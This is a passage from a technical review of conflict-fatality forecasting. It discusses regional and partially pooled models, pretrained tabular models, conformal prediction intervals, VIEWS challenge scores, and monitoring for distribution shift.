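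Adding more inputs did not make up for the small number of months, and on average the forecasts were slightly better without the GDELT series. The Nigerian model used 48 inputs in all, 43 of them economic or political indicators, and many were added or dropped from month to month. Attinà and colleagues interpret this as a change in what drives conflict. It could be, but with hundreds of correlated inputs, a few new months of data can be enough to replace one input with another that predicts about equally well.

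### Regional models

A region offers more data than a single country and more uniform conditions than the whole map. Mittermaier and colleagues grouped the cells with recorded deaths into 11 clusters by location, then merged the smaller ones to form six regions, each with at least 1,000 cell-months with deaths. They compared a global model for all of Africa and the Middle East with six regional models and with a combination of the two. For each component, the combination used whichever version, global or regional, had done better in that region over the previous three years.

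The table gives their continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the number of deaths that occurred. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the score for a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

| Test year | Global | Regional | Combined | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1376 | 0.1324 | 0.1444 |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1040 | 0.1011 | 0.1154 |
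| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1221 | 0.1181 | 0.1319 |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9293 | 0.9243 | 0.9398 |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1289 | 1.1263 | 1.1375 |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2207 | 0.2175 | 0.2236 |

Adding regional models to the global model made little difference to its performance, and the regional models alone were worse than the global model in all six years. Mittermaier and colleagues call the difference slight, which is true of the raw scores. But almost all cells are peaceful, so even a forecast of zero everywhere scores nearly as well. Measured against that forecast, the regional models lost between 15% and 67% of the global model's advantage, depending on the year.

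Choosing between the components raised the same problem as choosing a training window. Basing the choice on one or two earlier years gave worse results than using three, and using five was not meaningfully better than three. Mittermaier and colleagues suspect that performance varies too much from year to year for one or two years of results to be reliable.

All of these models used the same inputs, so the experiment tested whether it helps to let relations differ by region. For the most part, it didn't help. The experiment didn't test the other possible benefit of a regional model, which is that it can use data that exist only for its region, such as records from the West African organisation ECOWAS. A global model would have to leave such data out or fill in values for all other regions.

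### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a middle course between one model for all countries and one for each. Every country has its own coefficient, but the method pulls it towards the average of all countries, and pulls harder when the country has little data. In its simplest form,

estimate = B × country's own estimate + (1 − B) × pooled estimate

B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true coefficients across countries and s is the standard error of the country's own estimate. For factional democracies, a country with four onsets would have an s of about 2.8. If τ is 1, B is 0.11, so the estimate is almost entirely the pooled one. With 40 independent cases, s would be about 0.87 and B would be 0.57.

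The next table compares the expected squared errors of the three approaches, assuming that the pooled estimate is the true average over countries.

| Cases in the country | Own estimate only | Pooled estimate only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

With four cases, partial pooling hardly improves on the pooled estimate, and its main benefit is avoiding the very large error of using the country's own data alone. The improvement is large when the pooled estimate and the country's own data are about equally reliable. A country with no cases gets the pooled estimate, so it can still be included on the map. As a new war produces data, B rises and the model gradually relies more on local data.

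The weak point of partial pooling is τ, the spread between countries, because forecasters have to estimate it from the few countries with enough cases. If their estimate is too small, forecasts for an unusual country will stay too close to the average for too long. Partial pooling also treats the new country as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which would be a poor assumption for a war between two states if all the earlier cases were civil wars.

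Neither team tested partial pooling. Attinà and colleagues proposed a related method for the countries without forecasts, which was to match each one to a similar country and use that country's model. This would give every country a forecast, but each forecast made this way would depend on one match instead of on all the data.

### Whether pretrained models need less local data

The training data for a pretrained model can be unrelated to any conflict. The makers of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, trained it on millions of artificial tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) explains that they generated these tables with random neural networks and random causal models. A user gives TabPFN some labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and it outputs the predictions in a single pass, without changing its parameters.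 These predictions approximate Bayesian ones, which average over the relations that could have produced the labelled rows and give more weight to relations that fit those rows better.

A language model's training text may describe the war it is supposed to forecast. TabPFN avoids this problem because it is trained on artificial tables, which contain no data on wars, but it can therefore learn what precedes violence only from the labelled rows that the user supplies. It might learn more from a few hundred local labels than a model trained from scratch would.

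TabPFN's size limits also matter. *TabPFN* (2025) quotes the claim by the model's makers that it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The 368 months of data for a single African country are well within that range, but the grid data that Mittermaier and colleagues used have more than four million rows.

Some results from outside conflict research suggest that such models cope fairly well with shifts. *TabPFN* reports that the unmodified network can sometimes outperform specialised methods for covariate shift, which fits the idea that a flexible model often doesn't need importance weights. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* trains a version of the network for relations that change over time. According to the same paper, no earlier method for tabular data had consistently outperformed ordinary training under such shifts.

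In *Forecasting Food Inflation in Real Time with Tabular Foundation Models*, Linsky compared methods on American food prices from December 2023 to December 2025, after a shock had disrupted earlier patterns. Only TabPFN did better than always predicting the test period's average, apparently because the other methods extrapolated old trends. Conflict models fail in this kind of situation too, but the evidence here comes from one price series over 25 months, and successive months are far from independent.

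There is little direct evidence on whether pretraining reduces the local data needed to forecast conflict. In *A New Paradigm for Supervised Machine Learning in Political Science*, Schaffner reanalysed published datasets and concludes that pretrained tabular models match or surpass the best existing accuracy with much less tuning. He mentions conflict forecasting as a typical application, but his conclusion is about political science in general. Zakotianskyi's master's thesis, *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), includes TabPFN among three methods for forecasting conflict by country and month, but its main claim is that open-source models can match closed ones.

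The models are changing quickly. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) extended TabPFN to time series in *From Tables to Time*. In June 2026 Google announced a pretrained tabular model, which Kong and Das (2026) describe in *Introducing TabFM* as a successor in spirit to the company's time-series model. Neither model is designed for data in which 99% of the values are zero and some of the others record massacres.

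An adapted model would have to outperform some very simple ones. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (Chadefaux and Schincariol, 2025) compares complex models with autoregressive ones, which predict violence only from its own recent past. Across several countries and specifications, the autoregressive models did as well or better, and structural inputs such as economic conditions often added little or made the forecasts worse. An autoregressive model has few weights to estimate, so it needs little local data once violence has begun.

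More elaborate models can use the same history. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* trains HydraNet only on past deaths, arranged as a sequence of monthly maps, and reports better results than the earlier VIEWS models. HydraNet pools data across locations by learning patterns that recur across the map, and adapts to each location by keeping a memory of that cell's past. ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, searches for past sequences of deaths that resemble the current one and bases its forecast on what followed them. A user can look up those earlier cases and judge whether they are relevant to the present war. ShapeFinder takes about an hour to run for each forecast period.

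*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports that its model was more accurate at one to twelve months ahead than PatchTST, a general neural network for time series, and the dynamic elastic net. The alternatives did especially badly on grid cells, where most months have no deaths. Carammia and Iacus worked on both the new model and the elastic net, so they had no obvious reason to make the older one look bad, though developers tend to tune their latest model most carefully. PatchTST was not pretrained here, so its poor result is weak evidence about pretrained models, but it suggests that a design that works well on electricity or traffic data may not suit conflict data.

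*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* provides the most direct comparison of a pretrained model with and without local information. GPT-4 estimated monthly deaths in five countries, first from its training alone and then with information retrieved from outside sources. The table gives the average absolute error in deaths per month.

| Country | Training alone | With retrieved information |
|---|---|---|
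| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |

The retrieved information roughly halved the error for Israel and Iran, but left it unchanged or slightly increased it for the three African countries. In Ethiopia, the errors with and without retrieval are the same to two decimal places, so GPT-4 may have given identical estimates both times. The improvement for Iran is less clear because the accuracy of the trend implied by the estimates fell from 75% to 52%. All of these errors are hard to judge without the error of a forecast that repeats last month's deaths, which requires local data but no model.

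## Uncertainty estimates and monitoring when the distribution changes

Most forecasts so far give a single number for each place and month, which can hide the outcome that matters most. Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts with low averages. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, which averages 1.2 deaths. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one, which averages 0.6. An aid agency would want to prepare for the first and could probably ignore the second. Forecasters can add intervals or full probability distributions, but they estimate these from past errors, which may be a poor guide once the data distribution has changed.

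### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the forecasts of any model into intervals. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, use the split version, which trains the model only once:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model f on the training set.
3. Calculate the error |y − f(x)| for each of the n calibration cases.
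4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, and the selected error is q.
5. For a new case, use the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 deaths and the model forecasts 20, the interval runs from 6 to 34. The method guarantees that

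Pr(f(x) − q ≤ y ≤ f(x) + q) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, because a bad model gets a larger q. But it requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. If the new error is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

An escalating war breaks this condition, because the newest errors tend to be the largest. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and their average doubles after calibration, the old q covers only 68% of new cases instead of 90%. This drop can't be detected from the calibration data.

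Only the calibration data have to be exchangeable with the new cases, so a forecaster could train a model on old wars and calibrate it on a new one. Nine calibration cases are enough for a 90% interval, with q equal to the largest of the nine errors. But the 90% coverage is guaranteed only on average over the calibration sets that could have occurred. With nine cases, there is a one in 20 chance that the true coverage is below 72%, even if the cases are exchangeable, which nine successive months of one war usually aren't.

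### Coverage of violent cases

Average coverage can also be high when the intervals miss every violent cell. If 95% of cells have no deaths, for example, intervals containing only zero reach 95% coverage. Conformal prediction doesn't correct this. If a model always forecasts zero, about 95% of its calibration errors are also zero, so the q for a 90% interval is zero and the interval still contains only zero.

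One benchmark in the VIEWS forecasting competition draws its forecasts at random from the past 20 years of deaths. At grid level, Mittermaier and colleagues found that no more than 1.9% of its draws were above zero, so all its 90% intervals contained only zero. At country level, 87% of months have no deaths, so intervals that cover every peaceful month can reach 90% coverage by covering only three of the 13 violent months in every hundred.

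Randahl and colleagues' solution, bin-conditional conformal prediction, calculates a separate q for each range of outcomes. The user divides the possible numbers of deaths into bins and assigns each calibration error to the bin that contains the actual number of deaths. For a new case, the method keeps every possible outcome that is within its bin's q of the forecast. The table uses invented values of q.

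| Bin (deaths) | q for 90% coverage | Outcomes kept if the forecast is 10 | Outcomes kept if the forecast is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| 1–25 | 12 | 1–22 | 1–12 |
| 26 or more | 150 | 26–160 | 26–150 |

The final prediction combines the outcomes kept in all the bins. It can have gaps, such as one from 23 to 25 deaths when the forecast is 10. Users who find the gaps confusing can fill them, which cannot lower coverage. The method compares the error for the true outcome with other errors from the same bin, so coverage is at least 90% in every bin if the cases within it are exchangeable.

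Randahl and colleagues applied the method to forecasts from the VIEWS model of conflict deaths. They report that it consistently reached the intended coverage in each range of deaths, while standard conformal prediction covered some ranges too often and others too rarely. The method's intervals were slightly wider.

Separate bins also protect against label shift. A standard interval that covers all peaceful months and 3 in 13 violent ones falls from 90% to 80% coverage if the share of violent months rises from 13% to 26%. A method with 90% coverage in every bin keeps 90% coverage overall, whatever the mix of bins. This protection ends if the cases within a bin change, for example because a new war is far deadlier than the earlier wars in the top bin.

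In the invented example, every country with a forecast of zero gets the same interval, which extends to 150 deaths. The interval correctly includes the possibility of war, but it can't help an agency decide which peaceful country to watch. Using more bins gives better control of coverage but leaves fewer cases in each. A bin with fewer than nine calibration cases can't support a finite 90% interval, and the deadliest months all come from a few wars.

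### Conformal prediction for sequences of war and peace

Months from a single country are hard to treat as exchangeable because war tends to follow war. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition that allows for this. The paper describes a country's history as a sequence of states and assumes the next state depends only on the current one. Two sequences are then equally probable if they begin in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition.

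In this example, P is a month of peace and W is a month of war. The sequence PWW-P-PW-P consists of three blocks that each begin with peace, plus a final month of peace. Reordering the blocks, for instance as P-PW-PWW-P, does not change how many times each transition occurs. To test a possible future, the algorithm adds it to the country's history, reorders the blocks many times and compares the original ending with the endings of the reordered sequences. It keeps the future in the prediction set unless this comparison shows it to be unusually improbable.

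The method has trouble with countries whose state has never changed, which Basarkar and colleagues describe as pervasive in their data. Suppose a country has always been at peace and the forecast is for one month ahead. If the next month is also peaceful, every reordering gives the same sequence. If it is a month of war, there are no blocks to reorder. The algorithm resolves both cases with a random number, so peace and war each have a 90% chance of being in a 90% prediction set. The coverage is correct, but the set doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely.

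Fitting an ordinary Markov model to the same history doesn't help, because it would estimate a zero probability of war. Forecasters have to learn about first wars from other countries. Some conformal methods do this by treating each country's whole history as one observation, but they require the countries to be exchangeable. Reordering the blocks also assumes that the probabilities of moving between war and peace stay constant, and a concept shift may change them.

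Correct coverage is a weak requirement on its own. Basarkar and colleagues mention an extreme method that has perfect 90% coverage but is useless, because it includes every possible future 90% of the time and none of them the other 10%.

### Adjusting the intervals after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction, for which Basarkar and colleagues cite Gibbs and Candès (2021), changes α as outcomes become known:

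α_next = α + γ(target − miss)

After each outcome, α, the miss rate used to set the next interval, changes by γ × (target − miss). The target is the intended miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers α from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.082. The next interval is then set for 91.8% coverage instead of 90%, which makes it wider. A hit raises α by 0.002, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

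Adding up the adjustments over T periods gives

miss rate = target + (first α − last α) / (γT)

α can't fall below −0.018, because once it reaches zero the interval includes every possible outcome and can't miss. In the example, the miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 5.9/T. This holds for any sequence of events, without exchangeability. Over 59 months, at most 20% of the intervals can miss.

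A five-year average is of little use when war breaks out suddenly, because the same limit allows a miss rate of 59% over the first 12 months. If every interval misses, α falls below zero after six months, and the interval then includes any number of deaths. The interval may cover the actual death toll sooner if the forecaster adds the new errors to the calibration set.

The intervals adapt more slowly to a new war after a long peace. If a model forecasts zero deaths and none occur, every month counts as a hit, so α rises from 0.1 to 0.34 over ten years. Target coverage is therefore only 66% when the war begins, and it could take 19 misses in a row to bring α below zero. A larger γ makes α adjust faster, but interval widths vary more from month to month. Using one α for all countries provides more outcomes to learn from, but hits in peaceful countries would cancel out misses in the new war.

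### The VIEWS prediction challenge

The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge tested forecasts of future events, given as probability distributions rather than single numbers. Thirteen teams made 24 contributions, ranging from simple summaries of each country's history to random forests, Markov models and transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Each forecast was a set of up to 1,000 possible death counts drawn from the model's distribution.

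The teams forecast each calendar year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), they had to submit these forecasts by the end of June 2024. PRIO put them on a public dashboard and planned to update the scores every month.

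The organisers chose three scores, all of which are better when lower:

| Score | Calculation for one place and month | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the main score | ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx | Narrow distributions close to the outcome |
| Binned log score | −log₂((draws in the correct bin + 1) / 1,011) | High probability for roughly the right number |
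| Mean interval score | Width of the 90% interval + 20 × distance of the outcome outside it | Narrow intervals that rarely miss |

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, y is the number that occurred, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The log score uses 11 bins, from zero to more than 1,000 deaths. Adding 1 to each bin's count prevents an infinite penalty when none of the 1,000 draws falls in the bin containing y.

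Hegre and colleagues illustrate CRPS, where lower scores are better, with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 and B scores 30. If 101 people die, A scores 81.81 and B still scores 30. B has the better average if the two outcomes are equally common. But if nobody died in 87% of months and 101 people died in the rest, A would average 11.5, against 30 for B. Which forecasts do well therefore depends strongly on how often months are peaceful.

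The benchmarks needed no training. The table shows their CRPS for countries in the six test years.

| Year | Always zero | Last known month | Same country, past 12 months | Random months from all countries, past 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.13 | 20.17 | 14.48 | 23.58 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.48 | 9.15 | 22.46 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 23.70 | 21.34 | 31.42 |
| 2021 | 87.34 | 85.61 | 76.85 | 86.63 |
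| 2022 | 120.97 | 131.02 | 124.00 | 120.25 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 678.96 | 50.36 | 52.72 |
| Average | 56.84 | 158.16 | 49.36 | 56.17 |

Conflictology, the benchmark based on the past 12 months, was the best in every year except 2022, when it did worse than forecasting zero everywhere. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, so a country's recent past was an unusually poor guide. Forecasts based on the recent past can also be too high. The benchmark that repeated the deaths of October 2022 throughout 2023 had a very high score of 678.96. That month was probably exceptionally deadly in Ethiopia, where the Tigray war ended soon afterwards.

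For a forecast of zero, CRPS is the average number of deaths, so the first column also shows how deadly each year was. The scores of better models also largely reflect the number of deaths. Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their global model's yearly CRPS and the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different periods. A higher score for 2024–2025 than for 2019 could just mean that more people died. The organisers also planned to score the later period on UCDP's candidate data, which differ from the final data used for the test years. Comparing each model with a benchmark in the same period accounts for changes in the number of deaths, but not for the difference in data.

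Mittermaier and colleagues' global model beat the best history-based benchmark on grid-level CRPS in every test year, by between 0.3% (2022) and 9.9% (2018). They used simulated data to judge whether such small differences matter. Moving 10% of the correct forecasts of violence to the wrong cells raised CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027, so the model's average lead of 0.007 is equivalent to roughly three or four percentage points of correctly placed violence. They are confident that the lead isn't random variation, but the simulation doesn't show how much it would vary with a different set of wars.

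The paper's model came fifth of six on average by CRPS when the models were ranked separately in each country, but first among countries with deaths in the test year. Its average rank was low because roughly half of the countries had no violence, and there it scored worse than the benchmarks for always allowing a small chance of deaths. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of 100 deaths in a month and otherwise has none. A forecast with exactly those probabilities scores 0.01 in a peaceful month and 98.01 in a violent one, for an expected score of 0.99. A forecast of zero has an expected score of 1.00. CRPS therefore favours the correct forecast by only 1%, and the forecast of zero scores better in any test period without an onset.

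### Results for July 2024 to June 2025

Conflictology was leading in February 2025, partway through this period. PRIO named an observed Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius and a Bayesian regression model by Brandt as the closest to it for countries. For grid cells, the next best were the models of Mittermaier and colleagues, whose global model had beaten Conflictology in all six test years. This reversal suggests that a lead in the test years did not reliably predict later performance.

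Several things may explain this. The teams could see the outcomes of the test years while developing their models, which may have led them to choose models that suited those years. The switch to candidate data may also have contributed. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* shows that, in nearly the same months, the highest death tolls were in wars that had already begun. Forecasts based on recent history therefore had an advantage that they would lose in a year like 2022.

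Mittermaier and colleagues later wrote that VIEWS had ranked their models first among all contributions at grid level for the true forecasts. The ranking may not have included the benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether their models overtook Conflictology. The organisers planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, and it is still unclear how many of the 24 contributions beat the history-based benchmarks over the full year.

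Because the organisers added Conflictology after the competition had started, on the advice of their scoring committee, they decided not to hold teams to it. One team, Drauz and Becker, had used the same idea from the beginning, basing its forecasts on each country's recent record.

### Monitoring inputs and errors

A forecaster using a model can look for a shift in the model's inputs, which arrive first, or in its errors. The simplest check on the inputs compares the distribution of each one, such as rainfall or the share of news about the military, between the training data and recent months. A more thorough check reuses the old-versus-new classifier from importance weighting. If the classifier does much better than chance on rows it hasn't seen, the inputs have changed.

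Such tests produce many alarms of little practical importance. A forecaster who tests 70 independent inputs at the 5% level every month should expect three or four false alarms each time, even if nothing changes. With thousands of grid cells, a tiny difference can also be statistically significant, and the tests overstate its significance if they treat neighbouring cells as independent. Many real changes are harmless, such as a gradual rise in population that barely affects the forecasts. Input tests also miss a pure concept shift, because it leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged.

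Tests on errors can detect a concept shift only after enough outcomes have been observed, which takes years for onsets. If 2% of 190 countries have an onset each year, the expected number is 3.8. A forecaster who raises an alarm at eight or more onsets will have a false alarm in about 4% of years, assuming that onsets are independent. If the true rate doubles, the expected number rises to 7.6, but the chance of an alarm in the first year is only 49%. With two years of data and an alarm at 13 or more onsets in total, the chance is 75%.

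This test only has to detect a doubling in the total number of onsets. Checking whether the model still ranks countries correctly, or which of its inputs no longer helps predict onsets, is harder because it requires dividing the same few onsets into even smaller groups. Contagion between neighbouring countries makes the test even less reliable, because one regional crisis can produce several onsets without any lasting change.

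Ongoing wars provide much more information. If 13% of 190 countries have deaths in an average month, that is about 25 countries, or 300 country-months a year. Intervals with 90% coverage in those months should miss about 30 times a year, so 60 misses would be hard to overlook. The misses may still come mostly from one or two wars, so a forecaster should count them by war before concluding that the whole model has failed. The forecaster should also monitor violent and peaceful months separately, since thousands of correct zeros would otherwise hide the misses.

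### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

One way to monitor individual cases as well is to measure how far a new input is from its nearest neighbour in the training data, and compare that distance with the same measurement for a set of calibration cases. If only nine of 999 calibration cases are at least as far away, the new case is among the most unusual 1%. This could flag the first snowy image given to a tank detector trained in the desert, even if the detector's confidence stayed high.

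Predictions can be right for unfamiliar inputs and wrong for familiar ones. For example, a landmine model trained on Colombian data might fail in a very different war even though the terrain is similar enough that no input registers as unusual. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on how one measures its distance from the training data. If the inputs include the calendar year, every new case will look unfamiliar before long.

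When a case is too unfamiliar or too uncertain, the system can abstain and leave the decision to a person. Suppose a damage classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 buildings. If it abstains on 200 buildings that include 60 of those errors, its error rate falls from 10% on all the buildings to 5% on the remaining 800. Developers should report the share of abstentions along with the lower error rate, because a system can achieve almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest cases. The lower rate may not hold after a shift, since the developers measured it on old data.

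Mittermaier and colleagues suggest both approaches as future work, to reject conflict forecasts that are too uncertain to be useful. But a rule that rejected uncertain forecasts would have missed one of their model's own errors. In 2018, many people died in a grid cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, for which more than 99% of the model's draws had been zero. The forecast had almost no uncertainty, so the rule would have kept it. The rule would more likely have rejected forecasts for places with ongoing wars, where the range of possible death tolls is wide but the danger is already obvious.

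Damage mapping is easier to monitor than forecasting because analysts can check today's predictions against today's images. If they label 200 randomly chosen buildings in a new city, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% would mean about 40 errors instead of 20, which is enough to detect the problem within days. Forecasters can't check predictions of next year's conflict onsets this way, because they have to wait for the outcomes.
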